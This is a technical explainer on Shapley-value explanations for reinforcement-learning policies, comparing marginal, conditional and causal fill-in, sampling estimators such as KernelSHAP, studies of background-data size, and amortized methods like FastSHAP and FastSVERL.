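Suppose a network gives the correct output on (0, 0) and (1, 1), but returns 5 on (1, 0) and 0 on (0, 1). The agent's behaviour is unchanged, since it never encounters the last two states. With marginal fill-in, knowing only x1 now gives an average output of 3, and the scores become 1.5 for x1 and −1 for x2, while the conditional scores are still 0.25 each. The marginal score of x1 is now larger than any output the agent produces, and x2 appears to lower the output. Both changes come entirely from the network's response to (1, 0), a state that cannot exist.

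Impossible combinations of values are common with physical sensors, because several sensors usually measure aspects of the same thing. The joint angles of a robot arm determine where its hand is, so an observation that contains both the angles and the hand's position is partly redundant. Engineers often encode an angle by its sine and cosine, whose squares must add up to 1. If the sine is 0.9 and the fill-in draws a cosine of 0.9 from another moment, no angle has both values. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes the general case of a feature computed from two others, such as their product. If the two original features are known and the product is hidden, nearly every value that marginal fill-in draws for the product will be wrong.

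A model's builder can exploit this deliberately. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated illegally on real data but behaved differently on the artificial mixtures that KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations looked fair. A control policy can have misleading scores without any such intent, simply because its network extrapolates badly.

The policy's response to physically impossible states matters in practice in one situation, when a sensor fails. If a position sensor gets stuck, the policy will receive impossible combinations of readings and act on them. Its outputs for such states can therefore help an engineer predict how the controller would respond to a faulty sensor.

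### The argument for marginal fill-in

Janzing and colleagues make a similar distinction between a feature of the world and the number that someone feeds into the program. Within the program, the inputs are the causes of the output, whatever the causal relations outside it. Finding out what an input contributes therefore means setting it by hand and leaving the other inputs alone. Setting x2 to 1 by hand does not change x1, so x1 should keep its ordinary distribution. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where "do" marks a value set by intervention instead of merely observed, this gives

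$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_C = x_C)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_C, X_{\bar{C}})]$$

where Y is the output of the program f. The right-hand side is the marginal average. On this view, KernelSHAP computes the right quantity and the theory behind it is wrong, so researchers who "improve" the software with better conditional averages are making it worse.

Janzing and colleagues support the argument with experiments on linear models. In one, they repeatedly drew four features at random from a set of smartphone motion data, trained a model to predict one from the other three, and compared marginal and conditional scores with the true contributions. Over 1,000 runs, the marginal scores were closer. This result was almost guaranteed, because they defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from its average, which is exactly the marginal Shapley value for a linear model. The experiment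 shows how far apart the two methods can be on real data, but someone who prefers conditional fill-in would reject this definition of the true contribution.

Sundararajan and Najmi have a more practical objection to conditional fill-in. Continuous measurements rarely repeat exactly. If none of the values in the current observation occurs anywhere else in the recordings, any single feature is enough to identify the state. Whichever feature is revealed first then gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives every feature the same score, whatever the policy does. For the car, whose output changed by 0.8, position and velocity would each get 0.4.

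The usual remedy is to accept recorded states that are close to the current one. Sundararajan and Najmi tried this on a linear model of diabetes progression, counting values as matching if they were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of each other. The scores changed with the tolerance, and they found no clear way to choose it. Conditional fill-in also gave non-zero scores to the seven of ten features that the model ignored.

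They also show that conditional scores can point in the wrong direction. Suppose the output is 100x + y, and (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) occur equally often. The score of y is about +16 at (1, 0) and about −8 at (1, 1). This happens because y is 0 only when x is 1, and x affects the output far more than y does. An engineer might conclude from these scores that the controller reduces its output as y rises, even though the output increases with y.

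### The argument for conditional fill-in

Frye and colleagues objected in 2020 that marginal fill-in produces impossible combinations of values when features depend on one another. Shapley values measure how a policy's behaviour changes as more features become known. Beechey and colleagues apply the 2020 objection to policies, arguing that these changes cannot be interpreted if the policy is responding to a state that does not exist.

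Beechey and colleagues also think that the main advantage of marginal fill-in, a guaranteed attribution of zero for unused features, matters little in practice. Neural networks tend to use every input at least slightly, so truly unused features are rare outside contrived examples.

Marginal fill-in also separates slight use from heavy use, so this second point is weaker than it looks. If the policy's output is 0.99 times x1 plus 0.01 times x2, the marginal scores at (1, 1) are 0.495 and 0.005, while the conditional scores are again 0.25 each. An engineer could use the marginal scores, but not the conditional ones, to tell which of two redundant sensors the controller depends on.

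The objection about impossible states is much harder to answer, and it is especially strong in reinforcement learning. A trained agent often visits only a small part of the state space, so a random mixture of its observations can easily fall outside the region its network was trained on.

Much of the disagreement over which scores to use disappears once the question is specific enough. Conditional scores measure how much each reading reveals about what the agent will do. They depend only on its behaviour in states it visits, so they cannot distinguish between two policies that use different sensors to do the same thing. Marginal scores measure how the network responds to its inputs, and they are only as reliable as its outputs on the artificial mixtures. Beechey and colleagues accept that the choice may depend on the user, and their framework works with either.

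### What Kumar and colleagues object to in both

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional fill-in a "catch-22". Marginal fill-in can produce impossible states. Conditional fill-in needs a separate distribution for every coalition (256 for eight features). Estimating these distributions requires a model of how the features are related, which may have little to do with the policy.

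Conditional scores also depend on what counts as a separate feature. Suppose the car's scores of 0.5 for position and 0.3 for velocity came from conditional averages, and an engineer adds a second velocity sensor that always agrees with the first. The agent behaves exactly as before. But position adds 0.6 when the velocity is already known and 0.4 when it isn't, and it now comes after at least one velocity sensor in two thirds of all orders instead of half. Its score therefore rises to 0.53, while the two velocity sensors get about 0.13 each, which lowers velocity's total from 0.3 to 0.27.

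One proposed remedy is to count only the feature orderings that place causes before their effects, so that a reading that just copies another gets no credit. Kumar and colleagues consider this remedy itself a serious limitation, because the scores then depend on how much the analyst knows about the causes.

Some of their objections would remain even if all features were independent. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets the same score, even if one has a far larger value than the rest. They also show that a score is not a slope, using the function 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. At x = 1 the feature's score is +2, but the function is at its maximum, so any change in x would lower it. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for some functions with true-or-false inputs, features that are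 irrelevant by a logical definition can get higher Shapley values than relevant ones.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general measure of feature importance and should be used only in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. Control problems may sometimes qualify, since engineers often know how their sensors are related, and causal fill-in is meant to use that knowledge.

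### Causal fill-in and the robot lever

*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists causal fill-in as the third common choice, besides random and conditional values, and calls it "interventional". The name is confusing because Janzing and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues use the same word for marginal fill-in, meaning an intervention on the numbers that enter the program. In causal fill-in, the hidden features take the values that would result from a hypothetical intervention on the physical quantities themselves.

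For x1 and x2, the scores depend on why the two are always equal. If x1 causes x2, setting x2 to 1 doesn't change x1, and the scores are 0.5 and 0, as with marginal fill-in. If x2 causes x1, setting x2 to 1 also makes x1 equal 1, and the scores are 0.25 each, as with conditional fill-in. An unused feature therefore gets credit only if it affects a feature the policy uses.

Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021), in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, tested the idea on a small robot arm that moves a lever from one random angle to another. They trained its policy in two simulators, the second more realistic than the first, and then ran it on the real arm. The policy receives eight features:

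- the angles of three joints,
- the distance between the two fingers of the gripper,
- the horizontal and vertical distances from the end of the arm to the lever,
- the lever's current angle and its target angle.

The policy outputs four numbers. Three are the desired movements of the shoulder, elbow and wrist, and the sign of the fourth determines whether the gripper opens or closes.

Remman and colleagues recorded 15 real-world test episodes and picked three moments to explain, when the arm was pushing, grasping and pulling the lever. They filled in hidden features with values from episodes that did not contain these moments. They then compared KernelSHAP with causal SHAP, a method Heskes and colleagues introduced in 2020. Causal SHAP needs a causal ordering of the features. They used four levels: the target angle, then the three joint angles, then the gripper opening and the two distances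 to the lever, and finally the lever's current angle. Features in one level can affect those in later levels. This mostly follows the mechanics of the task, since moving the joints changes the distances, and the arm moves the lever.

KernelSHAP generally gave more credit to the distances, and causal SHAP gave more to the joint angles. In the pulling event, the two distances accounted for over half of the total size of KernelSHAP's scores for three of the four actions. In the grasping event, however, the two methods gave one joint angle about the same scores, and KernelSHAP gave another a larger score than causal SHAP did for the wrist movement.

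Remman and colleagues prefer the causal scores because the policy controls the joints, and it is difficult to control something without knowing where it is. This is reasonable, but the study doesn't test it independently. The ordering placed the joint angles above the distances, so causal SHAP necessarily gave the joints some of the distances' credit. A network that computed the arm's position entirely from the distances could get similar scores.

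For the grasping event, KernelSHAP ranked the lever's current angle as the most important feature, while causal SHAP gave it the lowest scores overall. Remman and colleagues call this curious, because the arm needs the lever's position to grasp it. They suspect that causal SHAP had moved the credit to features higher in the ordering.

They also acknowledge two weaknesses in the software. It required them to include the target angle in the ordering, even though that angle has no causal connection to any other feature. They put it first and relied on the algorithm to detect that it affected nothing else. This seems to have worked, since both methods gave it similar scores. The ordering also implies that the joint angles affect the gripper opening, which is not necessarily true, and the software had no way to exclude that link. They consider the charts most useful to developers and data scientists,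 and expect that other users would need a simpler form of explanation.

### Training the agent with features hidden

All these methods work on a finished policy that never learned to deal with missing inputs. The alternative is to hide features during training, so that the agent learns to act without them.

Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022), in *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained three agents to play Connect Four, in which two players drop coloured pieces into a grid and try to line up four of their own. One agent trained with full information, one with up to half of the pieces' colours hidden, and one with up to all of them hidden. They chose which colours to hide at random. The agents could still see which squares were occupied, so they always knew which moves were legal.

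Training with hidden colours made the agents weaker players. Against a search program that simulated 1,000 games before each move, the agent trained with full information won 94% of its games. The agent trained with up to half of the colours hidden won 66%, and the one trained at all levels of hiding won 47%. A more basic problem for a controller already in use is that the explanation describes the newly trained agent, not the existing one. Beechey and colleagues make this point about retraining in general, especially if the original policy was not optimal, because the new agent learns to earn rewards, not to imitate the old one.

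An agent trained with at most half of the colours hidden cannot supply values for coalitions of fewer than half of the pieces. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore computed "partial" Shapley values, which count a piece's contribution only in orders where at least half of the pieces are added before it. They show that these values satisfy symmetry, linearity and nullity but not efficiency, so the scores no longer add up to the change in the output.

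Beechey and colleagues object that a feature's importance may appear only when enough other features are missing. Suppose, for example, that an agent has learned to use whichever of x1 and x2 it can see, and training never hid both. Each feature's contribution is then measured only when the other is already visible, so it adds nothing. Both get a score of zero, although together they determine the output. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had criticized earlier methods for the same fault in their "1 OR 1" example.

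The objection does not apply to the agent trained at all levels, since it learned to play with any number of colours hidden. Its scores had a different problem, because its output was essentially random in many positions when more than half of the colours were hidden. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that this happened because the best move is poorly defined when the agent knows so little, and training did not push it strongly enough towards treating all moves as equally good.

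They also checked whether the scores identified the right pieces. They collected 500 positions in which the agent trained with up to half of the colours hidden was at least 90% sure of a winning move, and took the three pieces that the move completed into a line as the correct answer. Partial Shapley values found at least two of the three in at least 75% of the positions. Including the smaller coalitions made the results worse for both agents. Several faster methods without the same theoretical guarantees did better on this test, so satisfying more of the axioms did not lead to more accurate explanations here. (Another approach leaves the policy alone and trains a separate network to supply the coalition values.)

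### Explanations that belong to one policy

Conditional fill-in weights states by how often the agent visits them (the steady-state distribution). These frequencies depend on the agent's behaviour in every state, so changing what it does in one state can alter the explanation of an unchanged decision in another.

Suppose an agent still outputs x1, but a change in another part of its policy leads it into states where x1 and x2 differ. Each feature is still 1 in half of the states, but the two now agree in only three quarters of them. When only x2 is known and equals 1, the average output is now 0.75 instead of 1. The conditional scores at (1, 1) therefore change from 0.25 each to 0.375 for x1 and 0.125 for x2, even though the agent responds to both features exactly as before. The marginal scores are still 0.5 and 0, but they can also change if the new behaviour alters how often each value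 occurs.

Scores computed for one version of a controller therefore do not carry over to the next, even when the state and output are identical. The recordings also have to come from the policy being explained, as they did in the lever study. For large problems, where the conditional distribution has to be learned from data, one suggestion from Beechey and colleagues is to learn it from the replay buffer, the store of past experience that many algorithms keep for training. But this buffer usually contains experience from earlier versions of the policy, including random exploratory actions, so the finished agent may visit states in quite different proportions.

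## Estimating SHAP values by sampling

An observation with 8 features has 256 coalitions, and one with 27 features has about 134 million. Marginal fill-in runs the policy on every coalition once for each row of *background data*, the recorded observations that supply values for the hidden features. With 100 rows, explaining one decision exactly takes 25,600 runs for 8 features and about 13 billion for 27. A policy that controls several motors needs no extra runs, because each run returns all of its outputs. Exact calculation is still feasible only for short feature lists, so for longer ones the scores are usually estimated from a sample of coalitions.

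### Sampling orders of arrival

The simplest way to estimate a feature's score is to draw m random orders of arrival and average its contributions over those:

$$\hat{\phi}_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\bigl(v(P_k \cup \{i\}) - v(P_k)\bigr)$$

Here P_k is the set of features that come before feature i in the k-th order.

Each v in this formula is an average over background rows, but it doesn't have to be computed exactly. In Štrumbelj and Kononenko's version, which Beechey and colleagues restate, each draw is a coalition and one recorded state. The policy then runs twice, once with feature i known and once with it hidden.

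Suppose the car is at position 0 with velocity 0.02, and the recorded state has position −0.6 and velocity −0.01. If velocity comes first in the order, the contribution of position is the push at (0, 0.02) minus the push at (−0.6, 0.02). If position comes first, its contribution is the push at (0, −0.01) minus the push at (−0.6, −0.01). A single difference can be far from the true score, but the average approaches it as the number of draws grows.

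This version estimates each feature separately. A variant called ApproShapley goes through each order, adding one feature at a time and recording every change in output. With eight features, that takes nine evaluations per order instead of sixteen, and the contributions always add up to the full change in output. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, the advantage of estimating features separately is that it can use more draws for the features whose contributions vary most.

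### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP obtains all the scores from one regression:

1. Draw a sample of coalitions.
2. For each coalition, keep the known features at their current values and fill in the hidden ones from the background data.
3. Run the policy on these mixtures and average its outputs for each coalition.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts a coalition's output from the list of features it contains. The coefficients are the SHAP values.

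The fit minimizes a weighted sum of squared errors:

$$\sum_{C} w(|C|)\Bigl(v(C) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in C}\phi_i\Bigr)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i}\phi_i = v(F) - v(\varnothing)$$

The constraint is the efficiency axiom, with v(F) for the output when all features are known and v(∅) for the output when none are.

For the car, the output was 0.2 with nothing known, 0.6 with only the position, 0.4 with only the velocity and 1.0 with both. With scores of 0.4 and 0.2, a linear model would match the two middle values exactly, but these scores add up to 0.6 instead of the required 0.8. The best compromise adds 0.1 to each score, giving 0.5 and 0.3, the same scores as averaging over the two orders.

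This agreement depends on the weights. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression returns the Shapley values if a coalition of k out of n features has the weight

$$w(k) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

For eight features, a coalition of one has weight 7/(8 × 1 × 7) = 0.125, and a coalition of four has weight 7/(70 × 4 × 4) = 0.00625.

| Features in the coalition | Coalitions of that size | Weight of each | Total weight of that size |
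|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (or 7) | 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 2 (or 6) | 28 | 0.0208 | 0.583 |
| 3 (or 5) | 56 | 0.00833 | 0.467 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.00625 | 0.438 |

A coalition of one shows the effect of a feature on its own, while a coalition of seven shows what changes when a single feature is missing. Coalitions of four reveal less about any particular feature, and there are many more of them. The formula gives the empty and full coalitions infinite weight, so the regression must match their outputs exactly.

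*Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) describes the usual sampling method, which draws coalitions with probability proportional to their weight and then fits an unweighted regression. Weighting the errors as well would count the weights twice. With eight features, about 44% of the sampled coalitions would contain either one feature or seven.

### How fast the estimates settle

Sampling coalitions can make the estimates scatter around the true scores or be systematically off. Covert and Lee measured both kinds of error over 250 repeated estimates for one prediction from census data and found that nearly all the error was scatter. They also built an estimator with provably no systematic error, but its estimates scattered much more, so they recommend the original.

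In *Shapley Values*, Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) proved Covert and Lee's conjecture that the error of the original KernelSHAP shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of sampled coalitions. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many coalitions. The exception is a policy whose output is a weighted sum of its features, for which the regression is exact once the sample contains enough different coalitions to determine every coefficient.

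Drawing each coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the features it leaves out, improves the estimates with little extra computation. Methods that sample orders of arrival can likewise pair each order with its reverse. If two features have a joint effect, whichever arrives second gets all of it, so averaging over an order and its reverse splits the effect equally. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that one order and its reverse give the exact scores if no joint effect involves more than two features. For eight features, that takes 16 coalitions instead of 256.

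Neural-network policies won't satisfy this condition exactly, and pairing isn't guaranteed to help with every function. *Adalina* (2026) derives a condition that determines when pairing lowers the mean squared error. In the benchmark from *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, paired KernelSHAP converged fastest on data with 10 and 79 features, but methods that concentrated their samples on the most variable features did better on data with 280. Most control problems have feature counts closer to the first two.

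Newer methods also sample different coalitions. Leverage SHAP, which Musco and Witter introduced in 2025, solves the same regression but draws every coalition size equally often and corrects for this with weights in the fit. With eight features, a seventh of the sampled coalitions would contain four features, compared with about a tenth under KernelSHAP's weights. *RelShap* (2026) notes that the method has provable accuracy guarantees.

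These refinements hardly matter for a policy with eight or ten features, because KernelSHAP can evaluate every coalition. The remaining error then comes from the background data.

### Faster methods for networks and trees

KernelSHAP only needs to run the policy, so it works with any kind of model. Other estimators gain speed by using the model's internal structure.

Lundberg and Lee proposed Deep SHAP for neural networks. It compares the network's activations for the current observation with those for a background observation, and passes the difference in output back through the layers to the features. It assumes that the features are independent and treats each nonlinear unit as if it were linear between the two observations. Suppose a unit computes 2x₁ + x₂ − 2 and outputs zero when this is negative. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1) its output rises from 0 to 1. Neither feature raises the output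 alone, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. The simplest rule for passing differences back divides the rise in proportion to the coefficients, which gives 0.67 and 0.33. Using more background data does not reduce this kind of error.

TreeSHAP requires a model made of decision trees, which reach an output through a series of yes-or-no tests on the features. One version calculates marginal scores exactly for the given background rows, in time proportional to the size of the trees and the number of rows. The other approximates conditional scores without background rows. At a test on a hidden feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that took each one. Most of the policies discussed here are neural networks, so using TreeSHAP would mean first training trees to imitate the policy, and the scores would describe those trees rather than the policy itself.

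### Background data for six control tasks

The SHAP documentation suggests using 100 random rows as background data, a recommendation that comes from work on ordinary prediction models. An agent's observations are different because each one depends on the one before. *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* (Engelhardt, Lange et al., 2024) tested how many background rows KernelSHAP needs for trained control policies.

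The experiments used six simulated tasks with continuous actions. In one, the agent lands a spacecraft by controlling its main and side engines. In the other five, it moves a robot forward by applying torques to its joints. The policies receive 8 to 27 features and output 2 to 8 numbers.

For each task, Engelhardt and colleagues recorded ten episodes, which gave about 1,700 states for the lander and 10,000 for each robot. They used random sampling and, separately, k-means clustering to reduce these recordings to background sets of 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 1,000 rows. K-means clustering groups similar states and represents each group by its centre. They then computed SHAP values for a fixed set of 1,000 states from other episodes and repeated each run five times.

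To measure the error, they compared the scores from each smaller background set with those from 1,000 rows. They divided the scores for each action by that action's standard deviation, so that strong and weak motors counted equally, and took the root mean square of the differences. The errors closely followed a power law in the number of rows, N. The last two columns of the table show the errors for 100 rows, calculated from the fitted laws.

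| Task | Features | Error law, sampling | Error law, clustering | 100 rows, sampling | 100 rows, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 8 | 0.53 N^−0.53 | 0.54 N^−0.83 | 0.046 | 0.012 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 0.38 N^−0.60 | 0.23 N^−0.97 | 0.024 | 0.003 |
| Hopper | 11 | 0.50 N^−0.51 | 0.38 N^−0.71 | 0.048 | 0.014 |
| Walker | 17 | 0.42 N^−0.47 | 0.36 N^−0.64 | 0.048 | 0.019 |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | 0.23 N^−0.49 | 0.15 N^−0.57 | 0.024 | 0.011 |
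| Ant | 27 | 0.23 N^−0.44 | 0.12 N^−0.43 | 0.030 | 0.017 |

With random sampling, the exponent is close to −0.5 in every task, as expected when averaging independent draws. Clustering reduces the error faster in five of the six tasks. For the ant, the two exponents are almost the same, but clustering still has about half the error of random sampling. The number of rows needed depends surprisingly little on the number of features.

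Engelhardt and colleagues conclude that five rows are enough, because with five or more the error was below their threshold, the standard deviation of the SHAP values. This threshold is lenient, because an estimator that gave every feature the same average score in every state would have an error of about one standard deviation. An error below the threshold therefore only shows that the scores contain some information. For the lander, the fitted law for random sampling gives an error of 0.23 with five rows, five times the error with 100.

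Computing the SHAP values took minutes for the two eight-feature tasks and hours for the walker, the half-cheetah and the ant. Clustering added only tens of seconds, and random sampling took under a hundredth of a second. For the three largest tasks, increasing the background data from one row to 1,000 multiplied the running time by less than ten, so much of the running time did not depend on the number of rows. Cutting the background data from 100 rows to five therefore reduces the running time by less than a factor of 20.

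### Convergence to what?

The reference scores in this experiment also came from KernelSHAP, run with more background rows. The experiment therefore measures how quickly the estimator approaches its own result for a large background set. It does not test the assumption, shared by every run, that hidden features are independent of the known ones.

If a network responds oddly to impossible combinations of readings, more rows only bring the estimates closer to the misleading marginal scores. The robots' measurements are physically linked, so this could happen there without affecting the error laws at all. (Engelhardt and colleagues test the scores against the agent's return in a separate experiment, which hides one feature at a time from the agent.)

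The case for clustering is also weaker than it appears from the table. Engelhardt and colleagues do not specify whether they compared the clustered runs with a clustered or a randomly sampled set of 1,000 rows. If the reference was clustered, the steeper error laws would partly reflect the shared use of clustering rather than better accuracy. Another problem is that a cluster centre is an average of states, so it may be a state the agent never visits. With a single cluster, the method replaces every hidden feature with its average.

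Studies of ordinary prediction models have found clustering less helpful. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) found that cluster centres did not consistently represent the data better than random rows. It recommends kernel thinning, which selects actual rows whose distribution stays close to that of the full data. Thinning often matched the accuracy of random sampling with a half to a third of the rows, and reducing 20,000 rows to 128 took less than a second. Neither paper reports a comparable test on control policies, so it is unclear whether thinning would beat clustering there.

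### Rankings and the background sample

Engineers usually judge which sensors matter by how the features rank, and a small numerical error can change that ranking. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) examined this in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, using a neural network that predicts deaths in intensive care from measurements such as age, heart rate and blood pressure. They drew 100 background sets at each of several sizes from 100 to 1,000 rows, computed SHAP values with the SHAP software's method for neural networks, and ranked the variables by the sum of their absolute SHAP values.

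As in the control tasks, the scores became more stable with more rows, but the rankings still changed between runs. Yuan and colleagues divided each ranking into quarters and compared the quarters between pairs of runs. The average agreement was 0.87 with 100 rows and 0.92 with 1,000, where 1 means that the same variables appeared in the same quarters. A stricter measure, which also depends on the order of neighbouring variables, rose from 0.43 to only 0.64. The top and bottom of the ranking were more stable than the middle.

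These results are compatible with those of Engelhardt and colleagues, who measured the size of the error rather than its effect on how features are ranked. If two features have scores of 0.30 and 0.29, an error of 0.02 is small but can easily reverse their ranks. Yuan and colleagues advise using as many background rows as computing resources allow.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much both SHAP values and feature rankings changed between runs. They explained credit, income and medical predictions five times with different background sets of 100 rows. The explanations barely differed by numerical distance. But for a neural network that predicted credit problems from ten features, the three highest-ranked features differed in 49% of the comparisons between runs, and the top feature differed in 43%. With 1,600 background rows, the top three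 still differed in 19%. The calculation covered all the coalitions of the ten features, so sampling too few coalitions cannot explain these changes. On a medical dataset with eight features, the top feature differed in only about 6% of comparisons.

In the same study, clustering made repeated runs agree with each other but moved the scores away from those based on the full training data. On the credit data, the top three features with clustering differed from the full-data top three in 78% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. For a decision tree, they differed in 89% of comparisons with clustering and 6% with random rows. Agreement between repeated clustered runs therefore does not show that their ranking is correct.

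Hwang and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation with several background sets and reporting the range of each feature's score and rank. For a control policy, this would show whether the order of two sensors depends on which recorded states were sampled for the background set. These repetitions are still needed when using an automatic convergence check, such as the one Covert and Lee propose for sampled coalitions, because scores can converge with one background set and still change with another.

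## Training a network to predict Shapley values

Sampling starts again for every decision. Scores for one position of the car do not reduce the work for the next, even if the two are a millimetre apart, and a single update to the policy makes all earlier scores out of date. Following an agent through a thousand-step episode, or through its training, therefore means repeating the full computation at each step.

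Outcome explanations take the most computation, because every coalition needs its own return estimate in every state. The two-letter Mastermind game has 53 states and 8 features, which give 256 coalitions. Explaining every state would take 256 × 53 = 13,568 return estimates. Beechey and colleagues outlined sampling schemes for all three kinds of explanation but did not test them.

In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) present FastSVERL, a method that trains neural networks to predict Shapley values. The training is slow, but afterwards each explanation takes a single pass through a network. Researchers call this *amortized* estimation because the computation used in training is spread over many explanations.

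### FastSHAP

The idea comes from work on ordinary prediction models. The obvious way to train such a network would be to show it many correct Shapley values, but those are exactly what is too expensive to compute. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, avoided the problem by reusing the regression from KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP fits a new set of coefficients for every decision. FastSHAP trains one network whose outputs take the place of the coefficients for all inputs:

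$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{C}\Bigl(v_s(C) - v_s(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in C}\hat{\phi}_i(s;\theta)\Bigr)^2$$

Here s is an input from the data, C is a coalition drawn with KernelSHAP's weights, and θ is the network's parameters. At each training step, the network outputs a score for every feature of s. The loss compares the sum of the scores for the features in C with the change in output that C causes. Training doesn't use correct Shapley values as targets, but the outputs that minimize this loss are the Shapley values, apart from one correction.

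The correction is necessary because nothing in the loss forces the scores to add up to the full change in output. FastSHAP spreads any shortfall equally over the n features:

$$\phi_i = \hat{\phi}_i + \frac{1}{n}\Bigl(v_s(F) - v_s(\varnothing) - \sum_{j}\hat{\phi}_j\Bigr)$$

In the three-party parliament, where one party alone is worth 0 and any two are worth 1, the best fit without the constraint gives each party 0.4. These scores add up to 1.2 instead of 1, so the correction subtracts a third of the 0.2 excess from each, which leaves the exact value of 1/3.

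Jethani and colleagues prove that the correction never moves the scores away from the true ones. It works better when applied throughout training than only at the end. On census data, the average distance from the reference scores was 0.023 with the correction throughout, 0.041 with it only at the end and 0.050 without it. FastSVERL applies it only at the end, so it may lose some accuracy.

On three datasets, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 runs of the model to match the accuracy of one pass through the FastSHAP network. That comparison leaves out training, which took 694 minutes for one set of images. KernelSHAP took 454 minutes to explain 1,000 images, so FastSHAP saved time only after about 1,500 images. For another set, it saved time after about 130.

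### A network for the coalition values

The loss requires v(C) for every coalition it uses. FastSVERL gets these values from a second network, the *characteristic model*. The technique comes from *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), in which Frye and colleagues developed it for prediction models. For a behaviour explanation, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_{C}\bigl(\pi(a \mid s) - \hat{\pi}(a \mid s, C;\beta)\bigr)^2$$

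The network receives the state with a special code in place of every feature outside C, and predicts the agent's action probability from the remaining features. The prediction cannot always be correct. For example, when only the colour green is visible in the two-by-two grid, the agent's probability of moving north is 1 on square 3 and 0 on square 4. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0.5, which is the conditional average that the behaviour explanation requires. The squared error for this input stays at 0.25 however long the network is trained.

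Unlike the agent's policy network, the characteristic model learns to handle this code, which appears in nearly all of its training examples. In theory, any value outside the normal range could serve as the code, but Beechey and Şimşek found that large values made training unstable, so they chose values close to the real readings.

Prediction explanations use the estimated return instead of the action probability. In both cases, a *Shapley model* then trains on the characteristic model's outputs with the FastSHAP loss. For behaviour explanations, it outputs a separate set of scores for each action.

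### One value function for every state and coalition

For outcome explanations, each pair of an explained state s_e and a coalition C defines a slightly different policy. FastSVERL trains one value function for all pairs, with s_e and C as additional inputs, so that what it learns about one pair carries over to similar pairs.

One version learns on-policy, from new experience. At every step, the algorithm picks a state s_e and a coalition C at random. If the agent happens to be in s_e, it draws its action from the characteristic model's probabilities for C. Otherwise it follows its usual policy. The value function V then learns from the reward r and the next state s′:

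$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) = \mathbb{E}\bigl(r + \gamma V'(s' \mid s_e, C) - V(s \mid s_e, C;\beta)\bigr)^2$$

V′ is an older copy of the same network, which keeps the target from shifting at every update.

The other version learns off-policy, from experience that the agent collected earlier under other policies. It trains an action-value function Q:

$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) = \mathbb{E}\bigl(r + \gamma Q'(s', a' \mid s_e, C) - Q(s, a \mid s_e, C;\beta)\bigr)^2$$

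The next action a′ comes from the modified policy for s_e and C, not from the recording. The value of the coalition is the average of Q over the actions that an agent with partial information might take in s_e:

$$v_{\text{outcome}}(C) \approx \sum_a \hat{\pi}(a \mid s_e, C)\,Q(s_e, a \mid s_e, C)$$

The off-policy version converged faster in the experiments, but it works only if the stored experience covers the states that the modified policy reaches. It also has an advantage in large problems, which the small experiments could not show. With billions of states, the agent is almost never in the randomly chosen s_e, so on-policy experience hardly ever includes a decision made on partial information. The off-policy version accounts for that decision in the final sum even if it never occurred.

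Beechey and Şimşek prove that the characteristic models for behaviour and prediction, and the Shapley models, give exact values if the networks are flexible enough and training reaches the minimum of the loss. They have no such proof for the outcome value function, because it is generally unknown whether value learning with deep networks converges.

### Accuracy in small games

The main test used the Mastermind game with two letters, two positions and two guesses, which is small enough for exact calculation. Over 20 runs, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour coalition values, the outcome coalition values and the outcome scores. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which for outcome scores is a tenth of the penalty for one guess.

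Errors also passed from one network to the next, so networks trained on another network's outputs settled at a higher error than those trained on exact values. Outcome explanations are the most exposed to these errors because they depend on three networks in a row.

A version with three letters, three positions and three guesses has 15 features and more than 100,000 states, which is about the limit for exact calculation. The behaviour and prediction networks also reached low errors on this version.

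Mastermind is an easy test for the outcome method, though. Every guess adds a row to the board, so the agent never returns to an earlier state. Once it leaves s_e, it follows its usual policy to the end of the game, so an ordinary action-value function would give the same results without s_e and C as inputs. A fairer test is the small grid, where an agent that cannot see its coordinates keeps walking into the wall and stays where it is. The networks were accurate there as well, but the grid has only two features and therefore only four coalitions.

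### More features and more states

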